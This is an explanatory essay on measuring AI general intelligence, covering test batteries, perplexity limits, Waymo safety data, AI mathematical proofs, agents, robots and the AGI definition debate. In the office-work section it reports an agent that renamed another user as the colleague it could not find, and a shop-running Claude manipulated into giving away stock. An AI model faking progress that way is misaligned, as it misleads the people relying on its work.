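Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems and do not score a real one. To fill the gaps in existing tests, they announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. It accepted new tests until 16 April, and Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June. To produce a cognitive profile, somebody must also give the tests to a representative sample of adults.

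The framework also does not settle how to combine several tasks into one score for a faculty. If testers average the task scores, they will repeat the problem with the CHC total on a smaller scale. A model that reads perfectly but miscounts eggs could still get a respectable score for perception.

### Do tests made for people work on machines?

Psychologists use short intelligence tests to draw much wider conclusions about a person's abilities. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards can usually also keep track of a complicated sentence, so the digit task is a useful test of working memory. That inference depends on correlations found among people, and it fails for a simple computer program that can reverse a million digits and do nothing else.

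The *g* factor has the same limitation. It comes from differences among many people who took the same tests, so nobody can calculate it from one machine's results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the literature on human testing, which already defines it. Researchers can run a factor analysis on a large group of models, but a shared factor could reflect the size of the developer's budget as much as anything like *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which models' scores on different tasks rose together with the amount of computation used in training.

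Models also find different things difficult. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory, a standard method in human testing, could give better scores than a simple average. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the question. The formula assumes that a question has the same difficulty for everyone. But for a frontier model an advanced algebra problem may be easy and a count of stacked blocks hard, whereas for most people it is the other way round. Difficulties estimated from people would then give a misleading score for the model, so testers would have to check that the formula fits both groups.

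The tools a system can use also affect what a test measures. If it can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. But removing the tools makes the result less relevant to the product people use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the same tools to the people who set the human baseline. Under this approach, the same model can appear more intelligent with a better harness, as happened in ARC-AGI-3.

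The CHC battery's human standard is a well-educated adult, but three of the ten points for vision are for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of someone typing. An adult can sketch a dog but cannot produce a video of one without equipment. Burnell and colleagues list image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and people lack. Generation supplied half of GPT-5's points for vision, and the model scored only two out of seven for seeing and understanding.

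*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several definitions of AGI, argues that the battery has one clear strength because psychologists settled on the list of abilities before the dispute about AI began, so a company cannot quietly drop an ability after its model fails. But the audit notes that studies of people support only the psychologists' theory, not the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the scores and certify a result. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must use an ability on its own initiative or only when someone asks.

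These objections weaken the total scores more than the individual results. GPT-5 could not recall a conversation from the day before, which was a real limitation whether or not the task measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Testers cannot safely assume that a model has an ability they did not test, so a good battery for machines is much longer than one for people.

### Perplexity as a single measure

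In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking AI with a measure that needs no list of abilities. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict an enormous amount of text. If so, a model's skill at predicting new text should be a good guide to its general intelligence. The measure is

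log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to a token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 3, or 0.73. The perplexity is e^0.73, about 2.1, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training.

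Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

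The published figures also show that perplexity misses some gains in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored twice as high as GPT-4 on the CHC battery. Some of that gain came from images and sound, which a test on text cannot measure. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later stages of training.

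Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection with more data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and is rewarded for good results.

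To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
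| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had almost the same loss, but their scores on the index differed by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss and still scored below o1 and o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Anthropic's own models fit this pattern, as three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

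His other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he thinks a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

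Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 0.70 and 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies also test on different texts. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves.

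*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even on the same text, the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. One gets 90 right and always assigns 80% probability to the answer it chooses. The other gets 94 right but always assigns 99.9%. The second model is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse (0.42 compared with 0.36) because the measure heavily penalises its six confident mistakes.

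Kaplan supports sharing loss figures, but also wants companies to track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capabilities index would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not. But because the index is a single number, a rise from 127 to 149 does not show whether a model can count the blocks in a stack or remember what someone told it yesterday.

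## What narrow and general systems have done outside tests

Among systems in everyday use, driverless cars are the easiest to compare with people, because the police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its sixth-generation vehicle carries 13 cameras, six radars, four lidars and microphones. A lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance, so the car doesn't have to work out depth from flat images. The software matches the readings to a detailed map that already shows lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Many times a second, it identifies other road users, predicts where each might go in the next few seconds and picks a path and speed.

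By the end of June 2026 the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only three crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. With a count that small, the true average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison, because at the national rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

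Waymo's researchers take the human figures from police records for the same counties and weight them towards the neighbourhoods where the company's taxis drive most. They also raise the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

An outside estimate also puts Waymo's crash rate below that of human drivers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the rate was 68% lower over about 50 million driverless miles, excluding crashes too minor for a person to report to the police.

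Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in these cities, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Waymo has therefore shown that its cars are safer than the people now on those roads, but not that they are safer than careful drivers. The figures also leave out freeways, and none of the five areas they cover (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) gets much snow.

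Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so a taxi hit from behind at a red light counts the same as one that hits the car in front.

When a self-driving car's software can't determine what to do, it may send a request to a remote worker, who answers questions or suggests a path but doesn't steer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Crash rates don't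 capture this kind of failure, because a stopped car can block a street without hitting anything.

The crash record supports Zheng and Meister's confidence in self-driving cars, at least on mapped city streets. But the driving system is still narrow AI, since it can't load a suitcase into the boot and its skill at driving doesn't help it with any other task.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, which nobody can do by looking at the sequence. Laboratories often needed months or years to determine one structure by experiment. By 2022, AlphaFold's public database held more than 200 million predictions. Biologists still have to decide which proteins to study and what their shapes imply.

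### Mathematics

Frontier models are far broader, and in autumn 2026 they did their most striking work in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, a model that works towards a goal by itself. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an unreleased model produced the results, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time for each.

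One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game is a set of variables with rules linking pairs of them, so that the value of one variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it's easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. For games where no choice satisfies every rule, the conjecture is roughly that no fast method can distinguish a game where 99% of the rules can be satisfied at once from one where at most 1% can, unless fast methods also exist for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, this makes even slightly beating a standard approximation as hard as solving those other problems.

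Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students were close behind. Minzer had worked on related problems for seven years, and the three had recently proved a weaker statement about "4-to-1" games. On 11 September he heard a rumour that OpenAI had a proof of the full conjecture. The three posted a 95-page paper three days later, before they had finished polishing it, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

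In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 9% of them. It listed 63% of those as fully solved, which is 234 problems, or 6% of the total. OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 within days. No mathematician has ever solved 234 open problems across most of mathematics in one go, but someone who brought the model a problem of their own should expect it to fail.

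In November Anthropic and OpenAI settled another old question, about four hours apart. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*
permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent each combine 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, products. The minus signs in the determinant's formula allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* explains that the work for the best known method keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists using only addition and multiplication. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

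Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof of the conjecture and wrote the 70-page paper, while researchers helped to improve the presentation. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the related P versus NP problem will need new methods, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

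The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 says that every nontrivial zero of a certain function, the zeta function, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians care because the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One of OpenAI's October results showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). Leaving out smaller factors, for *x* = 10¹⁶ this gives:

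- October result: (10¹⁶)^(7/8) = 10¹⁴
- Riemann hypothesis: (10¹⁶)^(1/2) = 10⁸

There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶. The first limit is about a third of that number, and the second is less than a millionth of it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. He had worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took one prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's coverage as cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes how they divided the work. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One step needed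 a long chain of identical constructions, and Claude proposed letting the chain's length grow with the square root of the sum they were studying. Alpöge thought this choice would astonish other mathematicians.

The proof has no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

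1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem at the end is that statement, and not something similar but easier.
4. Several independently written checkers went through the proof itself.

Correctness is therefore not in doubt, but understanding lags far behind. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has started a readable account, with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), reduces the argument to thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove. The Unique Games proof was also hard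 to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told her husband, Aaronson, that it seemed like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

Human experts did manage to understand at least one AI proof, the October result on the zeta function, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Who did what

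People's contribution ranged from one prompt to months of expert direction, and all the models drew on mathematics that people had already published. The same was true of OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival solution that followed a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

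People also sometimes credit one machine with the work of several. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes within days of launching GPT-6 Astra. A stronger internal model found the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), but many people took the proof as evidence that Astra was AGI. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with a result from OpenAI, his employer's competitor. AI systems have driven taxis, predicted protein structures and proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no single system has done all three.

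### Office and computer work

Astra's scores fall steeply outside mathematics. AGI Society lists these results, which OpenAI reported in September:

| Test | Kind of work | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through typed commands | 57.9 |
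| AutomationBench | Business processes | 41.4 |

The list shows that a model can be nearly perfect at one kind of expert work and still fail more than half the time at another. We can't use it to measure how far Astra is behind an office worker, because the tests differ in difficulty and the list has no human scores.

Length is part of the explanation. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes a 50-step task with a probability of

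0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

To reach 90%, it would need to get 99.8% of steps right. Real agents can do better than this because they catch some of their own mistakes, as people do. In an office task, a mistake may also go unnoticed until a colleague opens the file.

The best descriptions of how agents fail come from studies of older systems. In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set agents to work in a simulated software company. One couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The next year, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents 240 real freelance projects, such as product videos and architectural drawings. Many sent back unfinished work or files that wouldn't open. Those agents' scores are too old to be much of a guide to Astra.

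Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. Claude found suppliers and answered customers by chat, while people stocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A later version did much better in the office. But when Anthropic put a Claude-run shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation. A test with fixed questions would probably miss this weakness, because nobody in it is trying to manipulate the system.

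### Robots in homes and factories

Developers can turn a chatbot into a robot's controller by training it to produce movements as well as words. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, did this in 2025 with a small model from the Gemma family. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", the system names the next step ("pick up the pillow"), produces about a second of motor commands, and repeats the process. After training in roughly 100 homes, it could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom in other homes, though it often made mistakes.

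Later that year the company trained a newer version on its own attempts, with human operators stepping in to correct errors. It folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso, with success rates above 90% on most tasks. One robot made coffee from 5:30 a.m. until 11:30 p.m. on a machine that was already familiar to it. The Coffee Test, one of the proposed tests of AGI that AGI Society lists, is harder because a robot has to walk into a stranger's kitchen, find the mugs and work out how to make coffee with an unfamiliar machine.

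Videos of robots often hide how much a person is controlling them. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. A remote operator in a virtual-reality headset could take over for chores the robot hadn't learned. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried one before the launch, an operator controlled everything it did, and it still took five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. A viewer who didn't know about the operator would have credited the robot with the operator's eyesight and judgment.

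Factories are easier for robots because the same parts arrive in the same place. A humanoid robot made by the company Figure spent much of 2025 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading sheet metal for welding. Figure reported that it loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running, or about one every 50 seconds. The work is useful, but one task at one station is little evidence of what the robot could do elsewhere in the plant. Most of these results come from the companies that make the robots. All of them are about a year old, so robots in late 2026 are probably better.

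### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought evolution explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are still bad at it and find it hard.

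Much of the record fits the pattern that machines are better at reasoning than at seeing and moving. A model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same year that Astra misjudged whether two more books would fit on a shelf. Driving fits less well, because it depends on seeing and moving, yet self-driving cars now crash less than people do. However, the cars avoid some of the hardest parts of both. They get depth from lidar and lane positions from a map, and they only have to steer, accelerate and brake, whereas a hand has more than 20 joints to control.

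Office work is a bigger problem for the paradox. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Kai Williams suggests that models may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding takes very little eyesight or dexterity, and evolution can't have had long to adapt people to tasks like making seating plans.

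A better guide may be how easily a machine can practise and find out whether it succeeded. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a model can try thousands of arguments and learn from the ones that pass. Driverless cars have recordings from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and crashes are easy to identify. Robots have far less data because somebody has to move a real arm to collect it, and a wedding planner may not learn what went wrong until the event is over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made a similar point after the Riemann proof. He expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz quotes him.

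The two explanations overlap, since many of the skills that evolution refined are also ones that nobody has written down or scored. They differ on which skills robots are likely to learn first. Folding a shirt should stay hard for a long time if Moravec is right, but it should become easy fairly soon if practice and feedback matter more, because a camera can be used to check whether the shirt is folded.

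## Arguments over the definition of general intelligence

The best-known standards for general intelligence measure quite different things, so a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggles to plan a wedding can meet one standard and fail another.

### Conversation, work and levels of skill

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so in 1950 he proposed a game instead. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Researchers at the University of California San Diego ran the game in March 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time, according to Johnson, who writes for the university. The researchers had told the model to play a particular character. Without that instruction, its rate was 36%.

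The result of a Turing test also depends on who is judging. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, mentions Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot that some people said had passed the test in 2014. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its mistakes.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that this definition requires wide coverage, better results than people and a high degree of independence, but not consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking. One difficulty is that automation changes which work is valuable. Companies once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, for example, but no longer do. If work loses its economic value as soon as machines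 can do it, the valuable work that remains will always be work that machines do badly.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, replaces the single threshold with five grades. Each compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
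| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by how well they perform. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "emerging" and placed no general system higher. This scheme allows for AGI that already exists and is still weak, but someone has to decide which tasks count before anyone can tell whether a system performs well on most of them.

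### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, published a definition with Marcus Hutter in 2007 that doesn't mention people at all. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
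- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could produce, with the total reward in each limited to 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
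- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment needs a 10-bit program and another needs 20 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. A score of 0.9 in the first adds as much to an agent's total as perfect scores in about 920 environments like the second. Complex environments still matter because there are many more of them.

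The formula captures breadth better than any list of human abilities, but nobody can calculate it, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment, so the same chess player gets a higher intelligence score. The formula also doesn't account for how much computing an agent does between actions, and the agent with the highest possible score would need infinite computing power.

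Researchers can get closer to a usable test by sampling environments. A proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, listed by the AGI Society, generates interactive tasks automatically and allows for agents that work at different speeds. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, but people designed its games by hand.

### One model, several verdicts

The evidence on GPT-6 Astra shows how much the standard matters:

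| Standard | Evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | The older GPT-4.5 passed | Almost certainly |
| Most economically valuable work | 59.3% on professional tasks, 41.4% on business processes | Nobody has shown that it does |
| Levels of AGI | Matches people at reading text in images, far behind them at inferring what a scene implies | At least "emerging" |
| Universal intelligence | None | Nobody can calculate it |
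| Learning new games as efficiently as people | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory settings | Yes, for these games |

Huxiu adds Anthropic's focus on how much AI speeds up research, and concludes that such verdicts cannot be combined into one overall assessment. It also describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave too readily. This case is poor evidence about Astra, but it illustrates the kind of judgment that the economic standard requires and the Turing test does not.

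Huxiu also argues that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, because everyone would agree if it had. This doesn't follow, since people who define AGI differently could agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun rejects the term. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Among his examples was chess, which he said people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

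Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general", even though any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

LeCun also has a mathematical argument, based on the optic nerve. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes or no to each pattern of fibres, for example "Is there a cat?" Three fibres can form 2³, or 8, patterns, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to assign a yes or no to each pattern. For the million fibres of a real optic nerve, the numbers are:

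- Patterns: 2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030
- Possible tasks: 2^(10^301,030)

A brain can perform no more of these tasks than there are possible arrangements of its synapses. Describing an arrangement of 10¹⁵ synapses takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, with 5 bits for each synapse's strength and 36 for where it connects. That allows at most 2^(4 × 10¹⁶) tasks, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

The arithmetic is right, but by this standard no physical system could be general. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe would have about 10⁸⁰ bits, which is also too few for almost all of the possible tasks. The standard therefore can't help anyone compare people with machines.

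Almost all of the missing tasks are also useless. Each one assigns yes and no without any pattern, and can be described only by listing all 10^301,030 answers. Failing at these tasks is a very different weakness from being unable to recognise a cat.

In an earlier interview LeCun gave a better example of human specialisation. If someone permanently rearranged the fibres of a baby's optic nerve at random, all the information would still reach the brain, but neighbouring fibres would no longer carry neighbouring parts of the scene. LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has done the experiment, but he is probably right, because the visual cortex is wired to combine signals from nearby points. An artificial network that connects every unit to every input would learn equally well with or without the rearrangement. But it would usually need far more examples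 to learn from normal pictures, since it starts without the useful assumption that nearby points belong together.

### Free lunches and Turing machines

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Hassabis mentioned, generalises this trade-off. Suppose a learner facing one of the 256 tasks with three fibres has seen the right answers for seven of the eight patterns. Two of the 256 tasks fit those answers, one with "yes" for the last pattern and one with "no". If every task is equally likely, any learner has a 50% chance of getting the last answer right.

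No learner, then, is better than any other at predicting what it hasn't seen when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. This supports LeCun's claim that successful learning always depends on specialisation. But real-world tasks aren't a random sample of all possible tasks. Objects persist, nearby points look alike and the same physical laws hold from day to day, so a learner that assumes such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems. Legg and Hutter's formula similarly avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving more weight to simple environments.

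Hassabis argued that, "in the Turing Machine sense", a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer, and Turing showed that one such machine can run the program of any other. Hassabis called brains and AI models approximate Turing machines.

Running a program is easier than discovering one, however. The 6502, the old microprocessor that neuroscientists tried to analyse, can run any program if it has enough memory, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. There is also a simple proof that no computer can learn everything computable from data alone:

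1. Take any program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones.
2. Write a second program that runs the first, then outputs the opposite of its prediction.
3. The second program's output is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong.

Hassabis's claim is therefore false if taken literally. A weaker version holds, because a person given the second program and a pencil can work out its output, and such perverse sequences rarely matter in practice. LeCun's point about limited resources still applies. A person could in theory calculate a perfect game of chess on paper, but working out even the first move would take far longer than a lifetime.

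*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible and rejects opposing arguments based on two mathematical results. One shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. The other, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process, which would include a brain. Neither result provides a way to find the right network or program, so neither shows that anyone will build AGI. But the failure of these arguments doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

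Hassabis's strongest evidence was historical. He wrote that it was amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This breadth is remarkable even without a theorem about Turing machines. But it doesn't all belong to individual brains, since thousands of people designed the 747 using knowledge from earlier generations. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats this collective ability as the foundation of human intelligence and finds no equivalent in AI.

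Two months later, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, LeCun, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) proposed superhuman adaptable intelligence as a replacement for AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything important that they do, and could also do tasks that people cannot. The paper recommends specialised systems over general ones. Yet a system that can learn anything important is close to what Hassabis means by "general", and someone must still decide what counts as "important", just as with "economically valuable". Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general", as both accept that finite minds specialise and that learning matters more than a fixed set of skills.

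### The argument that AGI already exists

In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego, from philosophy, linguistics and data science, argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, begin with the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They set aside views like LeCun's as coherent but too far from most discussion of AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

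1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or has mastered every subject.
2. People judge one another's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Language models show the same kinds of evidence, with breadth across many subjects and real skill within them.
4. Anyone who accepts this evidence from people should therefore accept it from models.

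They sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy; expert work, such as winning olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems; and revolutionary discovery. They argue that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and that hardly anyone reaches the third.

The argument is useful for exposing double standards. For example, if making up facts ruled out general intelligence in machines, false memories would rule it out in people. The argument's weak point is the fourth step, because evidence that is good enough for a person may not be good enough for a machine.

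### Does behaviour prove intelligence?

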